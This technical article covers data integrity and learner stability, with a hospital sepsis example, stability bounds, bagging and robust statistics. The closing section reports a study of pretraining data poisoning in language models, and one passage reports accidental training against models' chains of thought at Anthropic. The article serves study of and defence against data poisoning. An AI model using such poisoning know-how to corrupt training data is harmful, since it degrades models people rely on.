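# Data integrity and the stability of machine-learning algorithms

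## Data integrity and stability defined

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples. For a spam filter, an algorithm derives the sorting rules from many messages that people have already marked as spam or not, so nobody writes the rules by hand. If the messages or the marks are faulty, the filter will be too. Data integrity, a concept from computer security, means that data match their description and that nobody has changed them without authority or record. Algorithmic stability, which comes from statistics and learning theory, describes how much the program changes when the examples change slightly.

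### From a dataset to a model

A learning algorithm, or learner, is a procedure that returns a program called a model. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, treat the learner as a mathematical function. An example z = (x, y) pairs an input x with a label y, the answer the model should give. A training set S holds n examples. The learner A takes S and returns a model f = A(S), which is a function from inputs to labels. Most learners also make random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number r, called the seed, fixes those choices, so the model is written more fully as f = A(S, r).

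Take a hospital that wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its classifier receives a patient's blood results and either raises a flag or does not. The data pipeline is everything that happens to the data from the needle to the flag, and most of it is not learning at all:

1. Collection: a nurse draws blood, an analyser measures haemoglobin, white cells and the rest, and the laboratory system stores the numbers under the patient's name.
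2. Labelling: days later a doctor settles whether the patient had sepsis. That diagnosis becomes y.
3. Filtering: engineers drop unusable records, convert units and decide what to put where a test is missing.
4. Splitting: they set some patients aside for testing.
5. Training: the learner turns the remaining records into a model.
6. Testing: engineers score the model on the patients they set aside.
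7. Use: a new patient's results pass through the same filtering steps and then through the model.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements...* (2026), by Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, describes a real pipeline of this kind. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the first six hours of each patient's record. Of 65,366 patients, they used 45,756 for training, 9,804 for choosing between versions of the model and 9,806 for the final test. One filtering rule removed 11.0% of the chart entries from those six hours because staff had filed them after the six hours ended, so a model in real use would not have had them.

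### Integrity and quality

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives several definitions of *data integrity*. Most require only that nobody has altered the data without authority; one also rules out accidental change, destruction and loss. None requires the data to have been correct originally. Under *Data Integrity*, the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, quotes an industrial-control standard's explicit note that the term refers to the constancy of data values, not to what the values represent.

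Data have integrity if they match their description and nobody has changed them without authority or record. They have quality if they are correct, complete and suited to the task. Data can have one property without the other, but some writers use "integrity" to cover both. DataEval's *Data Integrity*, the documentation of a tool for checking image datasets, counts duplicates, outliers and wrong labels as integrity failures. These are sensible things to check for, but they can also occur in data that match their description and have not been tampered with.

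Suppose the hospital stores its training file with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. A year later the hash still matches, so the file still holds the diagnoses as the ward entered them. But the ward's doctors had missed a number of mild sepsis cases, and those patients were labeled "no sepsis" from the start. The file has perfect integrity but poor quality, and the learner will miss such cases too.

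Suppose a technician notices a haemoglobin value of 132 in a column where every other value is near 13. Someone evidently entered it in grams per litre instead of grams per decilitre. The technician changes it to 13.2 without telling anyone or logging the change. The file is now more accurate, but it has lost its integrity. Its hash no longer matches, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the edit was a repair or sabotage.

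Some data meet one definition of integrity but not the other. In a "wrong blood in tube" error, the blood in a sample does not come from the patient named on the label. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000 samples, probably an underestimate because staff under-report these errors. The analyser measured the sample correctly and nobody altered the record afterwards, so the data have integrity under the usual NIST wording. They lack it under the fuller definition because the record attributes the results to the wrong patient. No check of the stored file will find the error, because it happened before the file existed.

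### Corruption, poisoning and drift

Data can go wrong by accident, by design, or because the world moves on. The remedies differ, so it matters which has happened.

| | Accidental corruption | Poisoning | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes the data | Human slips, faulty equipment, bugs | A person who wants the model to behave differently | Changes in patients, practice or instruments |
| Where in the pipeline | Any stage | Any stage that feeds training, including records from use that go into retraining | Use, after training |
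| Does the change depend on the model? | No | Often, since the attacker chooses it for its effect on the model | Usually not |
| Hospital example | Drip fluid in a blood sample | An insider relabels chosen sepsis cases as healthy | An older patient population |

Accidental data corruption is common. According to HCPLive's *Can AI Fix This Hidden Hospital Error?* (2026), fluid from an intravenous line contaminates about 2% of complete blood counts. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* explains that the fluid dilutes the sample, so every count and concentration drops together, then rebounds when staff take the next sample properly. There is no gold-standard way to identify contaminated samples afterward.

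Accidental errors can be severe and unevenly spread. Contamination from a drip, for example, affects only patients who have one, and they are presumably sicker than the rest. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) points out more generally that errors in real tables are rarely independent of one another. It offers a tool that searches for the most damaging realistic pattern of errors, such as missing values or wrong labels concentrated in one demographic group. The tool targets whole pipelines, whereas poisoning attacks meant to lower overall accuracy generally target one specific model. It is useful for studying accidental errors because it uses an attacker's methods to find out how much damage an honest mistake could do.

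Telling drift from poisoning is harder than the table suggests. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, offers the rule of thumb that gradual change points to drift and abrupt change to an attacker. But it also lists a data feed's switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and such a switch happens abruptly. If the hospital's laboratory moved from grams per decilitre to grams per litre, every haemoglobin value would jump tenfold overnight, and the rule of thumb would wrongly suggest an attack. The change would be drift in the sense that matters here, because the data the model meets would no longer resemble its training data, but a line of code that converts the units would fix the problem without retraining.

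The model itself can also cause drift. If doctors act on its sepsis flags and treat patients earlier, some of those patients never develop the full illness, so next year's records differ from this year's.

### What "stability" means

In *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, Bousquet and Elisseeff describe a stable learner as one whose solution does not change much when the training set changes slightly. Their longer paper considers only the removal or replacement of one example, and gives several exact definitions that differ in how they measure the resulting change. They were thinking more of chance than of corruption, so the replacement is another honest draw from the same source, just as the hospital could easily have ended up with a slightly different set of patients. For data integrity, the question is how much the solution changes when the replacement is a mistake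 or an attack.

In machine learning, "stable" has at least three other meanings, which the notation f = A(S, r) distinguishes. Stability towards training data is about how the prediction f(x) changes when S changes while r and x stay fixed.

- Robustness to altered inputs: the model f stays fixed and x changes. A robust sepsis model does not drop its flag because a white cell count moved by 1%.
- Agreement between seeds: S stays fixed and r changes.
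- Smooth convergence: neither S nor r changes. The error simply settles down as training proceeds, without jumping about.

A learner can have all three of these properties and still be unstable in the sense that matters here. Suppose a learner counts the labels in its training set and returns a model that predicts the majority label for every patient. It makes no random choices, so every seed gives the same model. It has no training loop that could go wrong. Changing a patient's results can't change the prediction, because the model ignores them. But if the training set has 5,001 records marked "sepsis" and 5,000 marked "no sepsis", changing one "sepsis" label reverses the prediction for every patient.

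Agreement between seeds is the property most easily mistaken for stability, because engineers measure it routinely. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained each of their models with five seeds on the same patients. This measures how much a score depends on chance in training, but not how the results would have changed if a few records had been different or faulty.

Stability alone also doesn't make a learner useful. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical models after deployment, includes a sepsis system in which 6.4% to 7.0% of cases were positive. A learner that returned "no flag" whatever data it received would be perfectly stable and right about 93% of the time there, but it would never find a positive case.

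### Measuring how much the data changed

The simplest way to measure how small a change in the data is is to count the corrupted training examples. This number is the poison count k, and the poison fraction is η = k/n, where n is the total number of training examples. Despite their names, both measures apply to accidents as well as attacks. If the hospital trains on n = 10,000 blood counts, the rate for wrong blood in tube gives k = 10 and η = 0.001, and the rate for drip contamination gives k = 200 and η = 0.02.

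Counting works when there is a definite list of records to compare with. Drift changes the source from which new records come, so it needs a distance between probability distributions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event E:

TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If sepsis rises from 7% to 10% of admissions, but the distribution of records within the septic and non-septic groups stays the same, the distance is 0.03. If each of the n records in the training file has weight 1/n, replacing k records moves that distribution by at most k/n, which is η, the fraction of records replaced.

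Neither measure registers how far a value moved. A haemoglobin that goes from 13.2 to 13.3 counts as one changed record, and so does one that goes from 13.2 to 132. The change of units at midnight has a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, although it is trivial to undo. What a given amount of change does to a model depends on the learner, and eleven numbers are enough to show it. Here are eleven haemoglobin values in grams per decilitre:

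12.1, 12.6, 12.9, 13.2, 13.4, 13.6, 13.8, 14.1, 14.4, 14.7, 14.8

The mean of the eleven values is 13.6, and so is the median, the sixth value in order. If someone types 132 instead of 13.2, one record in eleven has changed, so η is about 0.09.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 13.2 becomes 132 | 24.4 | 13.8 |
| 13.2 becomes 1,320 | 132.4 | 13.8 |

A single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, but it shifts the median by only one place in the ordering. Moving the median arbitrarily far takes six bad values out of the eleven, a fraction statisticians call the breakdown point. Filtering can give the mean some of the same protection. If the laboratory system rejects any haemoglobin outside the range 0 to 25, the most damaging change to the 13.2 is to 0, which lowers the mean by 1.2. The effect of a bad record therefore depends on the whole pipeline,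 not just on the learner.

The choice between mean and median also affects whether anyone notices the error. A common outlier test divides a value's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, and DataEval flags anything above 3.0 by default. The value 132 scores 3.16, barely above the threshold, because it inflates the mean and standard deviation used in the test. No single value among eleven can score higher than that, however extreme, and no value among ten can exceed 3.0. DataEval also offers a version that uses the median and the typical distance from the median. On that version, 132 scores about 89, against a threshold of 3.5.

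### Why nothing crashes

A learning algorithm accepts any table of numbers with the right shape, even if a misplaced decimal point has turned 13.2 into 132. *Pipeline Quality*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning engineering, describes a grocery-delivery firm that retrains its demand model every day. After a software update, the step that fetches new orders fails. Training continues each night on the same old data, and the operators see successful runs and steady accuracy reports. In another case, the firm's payments to a weather service lapse, and a cleaning step designed for short outages fills in default weather values for weeks.

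Part of the explanation is neglect. Scripts continue with whatever the last successful step left behind, and engineers rarely specify or test the connections between systems. The chapter's other reason is that learning algorithms are designed to tolerate noisy data, so they still produce a passable model when the data is badly prepared. This tolerance limits the damage from a bad record but also helps to hide the record.

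Testing on held-out patients does not necessarily help, because their records usually pass through the same code as the training records. Ismukhamedova and colleagues had this problem when they applied their models to records from other American hospitals, which had counterparts for only 18.4% of the input columns. The training code had filled missing values with raw zeros, while the script for the outside data filled missing columns with the training average. A test that nobody had done therefore looked like an extreme value in training and an ordinary result in use. This mismatch lowered AUROC by 0.1329. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who did not, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Even with the rule corrected, the models reached only 0.7268 on those hospitals. The mismatch raised no error, did not change the internal scores,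 and looked exactly like a real difference between patient populations.

That resemblance is a recurring problem. In a silent trial of *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models inside a hospital's live records, scores on 12 laboratory-prediction tasks were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. The drop might be due to drift, to fields that exist in the data warehouse but are not available at the moment of prediction, or to a poor match between the two sets of records. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that the visible symptom of a pipeline failure usually appears several steps downstream of its cause. The symptom can also appear late. In the sepsis system from *Validation is not enough*, the diagnosis that would show whether a flag was right came 3 to 14 days after the prediction.

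Engineers can look for some of these faults before training. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) presents a tool that reads a training script, tracks what each step does to the data and checks the result against the requirements of random forests, which combine many decision trees. The tool runs in under a second. Without such a check, an engineer has to suspect the model, work out whether the fault is a bug or a poor choice of learning algorithm, and then find it.

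Data integrity can also fail at large AI developers. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) to the function that scores the model during training. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

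## Stability when one training example changes

One bad haemoglobin value out of eleven could move the mean without limit, but it barely moved the median. Comparing learning algorithms in the same way requires a measure of how much a model depends on a single record. Several definitions exist, and they differ mainly in whether the changed record is picked at random or is the worst case, which is roughly the difference between an honest mistake and sabotage.

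### Three definitions

Let S∖i be the training set S without its i-th record. The loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly the model f does on an example z = (x, y), for instance by the squared difference between f(x) and y. Bousquet and Elisseeff compare the losses of two models, one trained on S and one on S∖i. Their strictest definition takes the worst case everywhere. A learner has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every i and every example z,

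|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

Hypothesis stability β only requires the change to be small on average. For every position i,

E |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

where E is the average over training sets and new examples drawn independently from the same source.

A third definition, (ε, δ)-stability, falls between these two. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, state it for predictions instead of losses. For every training set and every input x,

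(1/n) · Σ P(|f(x) − f∖i(x)| > ε) ≤ δ

Here f and f∖i are the models trained with and without record i, the sum runs over all n records, and P is the probability over the random choices in training. If the learner makes no random choices, removing a record can shift a given patient's prediction by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the records. This is the average-case version, while the worst-case version requires the probability of such a shift to be at most δ for every record.

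| | Training set | Removed record | New patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | Worst case | Worst case | Worst case |
| (ε, δ)-stability, average case | Worst case | Random | Worst case |
| Hypothesis stability | Random | Random | Random |

The table lists the definitions from strongest to weakest. This order can be checked in the case where predictions lie between 0 and 1, labels are 0 or 1, the loss is |f(x) − y|, and the learner makes no random choices and ignores the order of the records. Uniform stability β then means that no removal shifts any prediction by more than β, which is (β, 0)-stability. In turn, (ε, δ)-stability implies hypothesis stability of at most ε + δ, because a random removal shifts a prediction by more than ε in at most a fraction δ of cases, and never by more than 1.

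A learner can meet the average-case definition without meeting the worst-case one. Soloff and colleagues describe a learner that memorises its training inputs, predicting 1 for any input it has seen and 0 for any other. If a patient's blood results are identical to those in only one of 10,000 training records, removing that record changes the prediction from 1 to 0, but removing any other changes nothing. The learner therefore meets the average-case definition with δ = 0.0001, however small ε is. It fails the worst-case definition for every ε below 1, and its uniform stability is 1, the worst possible value. The nearest-neighbour method, which is used in practice, copies the label of the most similar training record and has the same weakness. An attacker may need to alter only one record to change a patient's prediction.

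The majority-label learner, with its 5,001 "sepsis" records against 5,000, shows how the other two definitions differ. If it resolves ties as "no sepsis", removing any one of the 5,001 reverses every prediction, so δ is about one half. But if 7% of patients have sepsis, an untampered sample of that size will essentially never come close to a tie, and the expected change is practically zero. Hypothesis stability is therefore of limited use against sabotage, because it averages over untampered samples and an attacker has no reason to supply one.

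When a learner gives yes-or-no answers and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its uniform stability β can only be 0 or 1, as Bousquet and Elisseeff point out. It is 0 only if the learner always returns the same model. They avoid this problem by using a loss that depends on the score behind the answer and falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the score moves past the threshold.

Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Many later authors define uniform stability by replacement, and their constants can differ from these by a factor of two.

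### Why ridge regression is stable

Ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. It chooses the weights w that minimise

F(w) = (1/n) · Σ (w·xⱼ − yⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the average squared error on the training set. The second is a penalty on large weights, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and the regularisation strength λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Assume that labels lie between 0 and 1, that no input vector is longer than κ, and that no prediction misses its label by more than 1. Let w be the weights from the full training set and v the weights without record i. Write G for the objective without record i's error term, keeping the factor 1/n, and d for the distance ‖w − v‖. Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof then comes down to four steps:

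1. Because of the penalty, moving a distance d away from the minimum of either objective raises it by at least λd². So F(v) ≥ F(w) + λd² and G(w) ≥ G(v) + λd².
2. Add the two inequalities. F and G differ only in record i's error term, so everything else cancels, leaving 2λd² ≤ (1/n) · [ℓ(v, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ)].
3. The two predictions for record i differ by at most κd. With errors no larger than 1, the squared error changes at most twice as fast as the prediction, so the right-hand side is at most 2κd/n. Hence d ≤ κ/(λn).
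4. For any other patient, the loss also changes by at most 2κd. Hence β ≤ 2κ²/(λn).

With κ = 1, λ = 1 and n = 10,000, β is at most 0.0002. The record has little influence because its loss is divided by n in the average, while the penalty on the model's weights is not.

The bound κ is an assumption about the data, and a bad record can violate it. Suppose haemoglobin is the only input and the pipeline divides it by 25, so values up to 25 become inputs of at most 1. If a value of 1,320 gets through, the input is 52.8, and the bound on β, which grows with κ², rises almost 2,800-fold. A range check before training therefore helps make the learner stable.

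Bousquet and Elisseeff's constant also depends on the assumption about errors. The penalty alone guarantees only that prediction errors are at most 1 + κ/√λ. Allowing for errors that large multiplies the bound by 4 at λ = 1 and by 121 at λ = 0.01, but the bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm picks one training record at a time and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that record. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compared two runs that make the same random choices on training sets that differ in one record. All their results assume that moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld and its slope by at most sd. In the table, αₜ is the size of step t, and T is the number of steps.

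| Loss as a function of the weights | Condition on the steps | Bound on the change in loss when one record is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom) | αₜ ≤ 2/s | (2L²/n) · Σ αₜ |
| Strongly convex (curvature at least μ everywhere) | Constant, at most 1/s, with weights kept in a bounded region | 2L²/(μn) |
| Not convex, loss between 0 and 1 | αₜ ≤ c/t, never increasing | Roughly T^(1 − 1/(sc+1)) / n |

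When the loss is convex, a step on a record that both training sets share cannot push the two runs further apart. A step on the record that differs can add up to 2αL to the distance between them, but each step has a 1/n chance of picking that record. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step. When the loss is strongly convex, steps on shared records bring the runs closer together, so the bound no longer depends on how long training lasts.

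Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even a step on the same record can widen the gap between the two runs, by a factor of up to 1 + αs. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that a run usually takes a while to reach the record that differs, so the steps have become small by the time the runs separate. The chance of reaching that record in the first m steps is at most m/n.

How useful these bounds are depends on the constants. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and a constant step of 0.01, the convex bound grows by 0.02 with every pass through the data and reaches 0.2 after ten passes. In the non-convex case, with L = c = 1, ten passes give a bound of about 0.09 if s = 1. If s = 10, the bound is about 4.1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

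Training in practice often breaks the step-size condition too. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, trained some of their image classifiers with a constant step of 0.1 for the first 100 passes, each hundreds of steps long. To fit that schedule under c/t, c would have to be in the thousands. For networks like these, the theorem explains why short training and shrinking steps help, but it doesn't give a usable β.

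Some common training techniques improve the bounds. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, counteracts s. Gradient clipping, which cuts any overly large step down to a fixed size, limits L. Clipping is useful for data integrity because it limits how far one record can move the weights in a single step, whatever values the record contains.

### Training error and true error

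Bousquet and Elisseeff studied how far a model's training error can be trusted. The training error R_emp is the average loss on the training records, and the true error R is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Training error is usually too low because the model was fitted to those records. A training record differs from a new example only in having been used for training, so one can swap the two and measure how much the loss changes. For a uniformly stable learner, the loss changes by at most 2β, so the average gap between R and R_emp over training sets is also at most 2β.

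A hospital has only one training set, so it needs a bound that holds with high probability. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least 1 − τ,

R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4nβ + M) · √(ln(1/τ) / (2n))

where M is the largest possible loss. Take n = 10,000, β = 0.0002, M = 1 and τ = 0.05. The square root is about 0.0122 and the bracket is 9, so the true error exceeds the training error by at most 0.11, with 95% confidence. If λ is 0.1 instead of 1, β rises to 0.002 and the margin becomes 0.995, which is useless when the loss never exceeds 1.

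The trouble is the term 4nβ, which still grows like β√n after multiplication by the square root. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, noted that the bound is therefore meaningless for many learners whose β is 1/√n or more, and they proved a better one. They improved it again in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), leaving only factors of log n to remove. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, have now removed those. The gap is at most of order

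β · ln(1/τ) + M · √(ln(1/τ) / n)

*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a learner whose gap is that large, up to a constant factor. A better guarantee therefore has to use information beyond β and M, such as the shape of the loss or the distribution of the data.

The newer bound is sharper when n is large. For the hospital's 10,000 records, combining Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's explicit constants with Markov's inequality gives a margin of about 0.17, which is worse than the 0.11 from the 2002 bound. But with 100 million records and β = 1/√n, the new margin is 0.054, compared with 4.9 from the 2002 bound.

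### From one record to k

Corruption rarely stops at one record. To get from a clean training set to one with k bad records, replace them one at a time. Each replacement changes the loss on any example by at most 2β, so the total change is at most 2kβ. If β ≤ C/n for some constant C, then

total change ≤ 2kβ ≤ 2Ck/n = 2Cη

The bound no longer depends on the size of the training set, only on the poison fraction η. For ridge regression with κ = λ = 1, C is 2. At the rate for wrong blood in tube, η = 0.001, the loss on any patient changes by at most 0.004. At the rate for drip contamination, η = 0.02, it changes by at most 0.08. Collecting ten times as many records doesn't lower either figure if the new records are bad at the same rate, but it does help if the number of bad records stays at ten.

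This holds only while β shrinks like 1/n, and for gradient descent it may not. With a constant step α and a fixed number of passes, the sum of the step sizes grows in proportion to n, which cancels the 1/n in the convex bound and leaves 2L²α times the number of passes. In the earlier example, that was 0.2 per replaced record whether the hospital has ten thousand records or ten million, so five bad records bring the bound to 1. The actual damage may be far smaller, but proving that would require a tighter bound.

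The argument also needs uniform stability, which covers every training set, including one that already contains bad records. Hypothesis stability stops applying after the first malicious replacement, because the training set is then no longer a random sample from the data distribution. Average-case (ε, δ)-stability is enough when records are lost at random. If k records go missing this way, the chance that a given prediction moves by more than kε is at most about kδ. This bound doesn't cover deliberate removal, because an attacker would target the influential records.

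The bound 2Cη limits the change in loss, but a tiny change in a score can still reverse a decision. If the hospital raises a flag at 0.5, a drop in the score from 0.501 to 0.499 removes the flag.

### Bagging

Many useful learners, such as deep decision trees, are unstable. Bagging makes them more stable. In the version called subbagging, an engineer draws a random subset, or bag, of m of the n records, trains a model on it, repeats this many times and averages the models' predictions. Any given record is in a fraction p = m/n of the bags on average, and the models from the other bags are trained without it.

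Soloff and colleagues prove that this works for any learner whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. They make no assumptions about how the data arose or how the learner works. With an unlimited number of bags, the averaged model is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

δε² ≥ p / ((1 − p) · 4(n − 1))

With n = 10,000 records and bags of 5,000, p = 1/2 and the right-hand side is 1/39,996, or about 0.000025. For ε = 0.05 this gives δ = 0.01, so at most 100 of the 10,000 records could each, if removed on its own, shift a given patient's score by more than 0.05. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 25 records.

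The records' combined influence is limited because predictions between 0 and 1 can vary only so much from bag to bag, and each record accounts for a nearly separate part of that variation. With half-size bags, the squares of all n single-record effects add up to at most about 1/4. This limit allows 100 effects of 0.05, 25 effects of 0.1, or one effect of 0.5.

Removing a single record can change the prediction by 0.5 when the memorising learner is bagged. Models trained on the half of the bags that contain the patient's record predict 1 and the rest predict 0, so removing the record lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. Soloff and colleagues show that no single record can shift a bagged prediction by more than p, the fraction of bags that contain it, and that for some learners this bound cannot be improved. Worst-case stability at ε = 0.05 therefore requires bags of at most 500 records out of 10,000,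 which usually makes each model less accurate.

In practice, bagging uses a finite number of bags, which weakens the guarantee. With B bags, ε grows by √((2/B) · ln(4/δ′)) and δ grows by δ′, where δ′ is a small chosen probability. For δ′ = 0.01, 10,000 bags add 0.035 to ε, but 100 bags add 0.35, far more than the original 0.05. A forest of 100 trees may well be stable, but this theorem provides only a weak guarantee for it.

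In simulations, Soloff and colleagues used 10,000 bags, each with half the records. Logistic regression with almost no penalty was highly unstable when trained on 500 records with 200 inputs. Regression trees up to 50 levels deep, trained on 500 records with 40 inputs, were also highly unstable. With bagging, both met the guarantee. With 1,000 records, logistic regression was already stable without bagging, and adding it made little difference.

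The theorem covers the removal of only one record. Half-size bags offer little protection against a group of bad records, because if the file contains ten, only about one bag in a thousand avoids them all.

### Stable but wrong

A learner that ignores its data has β = 0, and its training error estimates its true error very well, but both errors may be large. Ridge regression approaches this extreme as λ grows. Suppose every input is 1 and the correct answer is always 1. Ridge regression then predicts 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.1 for λ = 9. Over the same range, with n = 10,000, the bound on β falls from 0.002 to about 0.00002. At λ = 1, the value that made the hospital's error bound informative, every prediction on these data is half the correct answer.

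Poisoned data cause a different problem, because a model trained on them can look accurate as well as stable. Wang and colleagues study adversarial training, in which the learner trains on inputs altered slightly to raise its loss. They prove (proposition 24) that the bound from uniform stability stays exactly the same when an attacker changes every example by a fixed rule before training. The smoothness assumptions cover all possible records, including poisoned ones, so two runs on poisoned data diverge no faster than two runs on clean data.

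But the bound now limits the gap between the error on the poisoned training set and the error on new examples poisoned by the same rule, and real patients do not come from that distribution. Suppose 7% of the hospital's patients have sepsis, and 3% of all patients have a mild form that someone relabels as "no sepsis" before the engineers split off the test set. A model that learns these labels perfectly makes no errors in training or testing, but on the ward it misses 43% of sepsis cases.

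Wang and colleagues saw something similar in experiments with images. They poisoned both the training and the test images to imitate a poisoned distribution. Stronger attacks lowered the models' test accuracy under adversarial alterations, but also narrowed the gap between training and test results. Choosing a model for its narrow gap would therefore have favored the more heavily poisoned one.

The bound for k changes does allow a comparison with clean data. The hospital's relabelling changed 3% of the records, so for ridge regression with κ = λ = 1, the loss on any patient is at most 0.12 higher than it would have been with the correct labels. To calculate this limit, the hospital has to know the fraction of records changed, which it can't determine from the training error or the test error. When an attacker alters every record, as in the image experiments, η is 1 and the formula gives a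 limit of 4, which is uninformative because the loss is always between 0 and 1.

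## How far a fraction of bad data moves a model

For a stable learner, a fraction η of bad records can do at most 2Cη of damage. The actual damage depends on what the bad records contain and may be far smaller. Robust statistics, a field that Peter Huber and Frank Hampel developed from the 1960s, offers ways to calculate the actual damage. The calculation starts by treating the learner's data as a mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ, where P is the distribution of clean records and Q is the distribution of bad ones.

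### Influence functions and breakdown points

Hampel's influence function measures the effect of a very small dose. Suppose a fraction η of the data all take the same bad value z, and write T(η) for the resulting estimate. The influence of z is the shift per unit of contamination as the dose shrinks to nothing:

influence of z = limit of (T(η) − T(0)) / η as η → 0

For the mean, the influence of a bad value z is z minus the clean mean. This has no upper limit, which is why 1,320 did so much more harm than 132 among the eleven haemoglobin readings. For the median, the influence depends only on which side of the median z falls. If clean readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no value has an influence above about 1.25, so 1% of bad readings can move the median by only about 0.013.

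The influence function is a slope at η = 0, so it becomes unreliable as η grows. If 40% of the readings are bad and all of them are too high, the slope gives a shift of 0.5 in the median, but the true shift is 0.97. The median's breakdown point, the fraction at which bad readings can move it to any value, is 50%, and the mean's is zero.

### The shift in a model's parameters

A model's parameters θ, such as the weights in ridge regression, respond to bad data in much the same way. Let L_P(θ) be the average loss on clean data, L_Q(θ) the average loss on bad data, and θ₀ the parameters that minimise L_P.

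1. On the mixture, the learner minimises (1 − η)L_P(θ) + ηL_Q(θ).
2. At θ₀ the clean loss is flat, but the mixture's loss has a slope of ηg, where g = ∇L_Q(θ₀) − ∇L_P(θ₀) is the difference between the two gradients.
3. Moving the parameters by a small step d changes the slope by about Hd. The curvature H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_P.
4. The new minimum is where the slope is zero again, so ηg + Hd = 0 and

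d ≈ −ηH⁻¹g

The gradient difference g measures how strongly the bad data pull on the parameters, and it is zero if the pulls from individual examples cancel out. The curvature H measures how strongly the clean data hold the parameters in place. If the fraction of bad data η is 0.01 and the pull is 1, a parameter with curvature 2 moves by 0.005, while one with curvature 0.02 moves by 0.5.

In ridge regression, the penalty keeps the curvature at 2λ or more, which is why a single record could move the weights so little in the stability proof.

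### Why the damage should grow with η²

The mean is the model with a single parameter θ that minimises the average squared error. Suppose every bad value lies 10 units above the clean mean. Then H = 2 and g = −20, so the estimate shifts by 10η. The average squared error on clean data rises by the square of that shift:

| Bad values | Shift in the estimate | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
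| 2% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

When the fraction of bad data is small, doubling it moves the model's parameters about twice as far and roughly quadruples the increase in loss on clean data. The increase grows with the square of the distance because the parameters start at a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero.

This is consistent with the ceiling 2Cη, which grows in proportion to η, because that ceiling applies to each patient separately. With 1% contamination, a patient whose value is 2 units below the mean has a squared error of 4.41 instead of 4, while a patient 2 units above it has 3.61. These changes of +0.41 and −0.39 nearly cancel, so the average error can stay almost the same while the errors for particular patients change about forty times as much as the average does.

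If the η² rule held generally, cutting contamination from 1% to 0.1% would remove 99% of the average damage, and there would be little reason to find and remove the last few bad records.

### The power law in pretraining

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, tested the rule on language models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. They listed five model sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, with training budgets of 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text.

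The bad data were invented chat exchanges, inserted at random points in the text. In one version the replies were random characters, and in the other they were French translations of English documents. Here η is the share of tokens, not of records. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, schedule and number of tokens, then compared the two on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

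damage ≈ C · ηᵃ

Smooth theory predicts a = 2, but the fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers. They began near 1, then fell towards 0 during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher in larger models. Comparisons across sizes need some caution, because the largest model's listed budget is about twice what the stated formula gives.

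The exponent a matters most when the contaminated fraction η is small. If η falls tenfold, the damage falls a hundredfold when a = 2, tenfold when a = 1, and only about threefold when a = 0.5.

#### The analyticity barrier

Halder and colleagues prove that, under certain premises, the damage must start at η² and can contain only whole-number powers of η. They call this the analyticity barrier, because an analytic function is one that a power series describes exactly near a given point. For small η, the damage is

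(η²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

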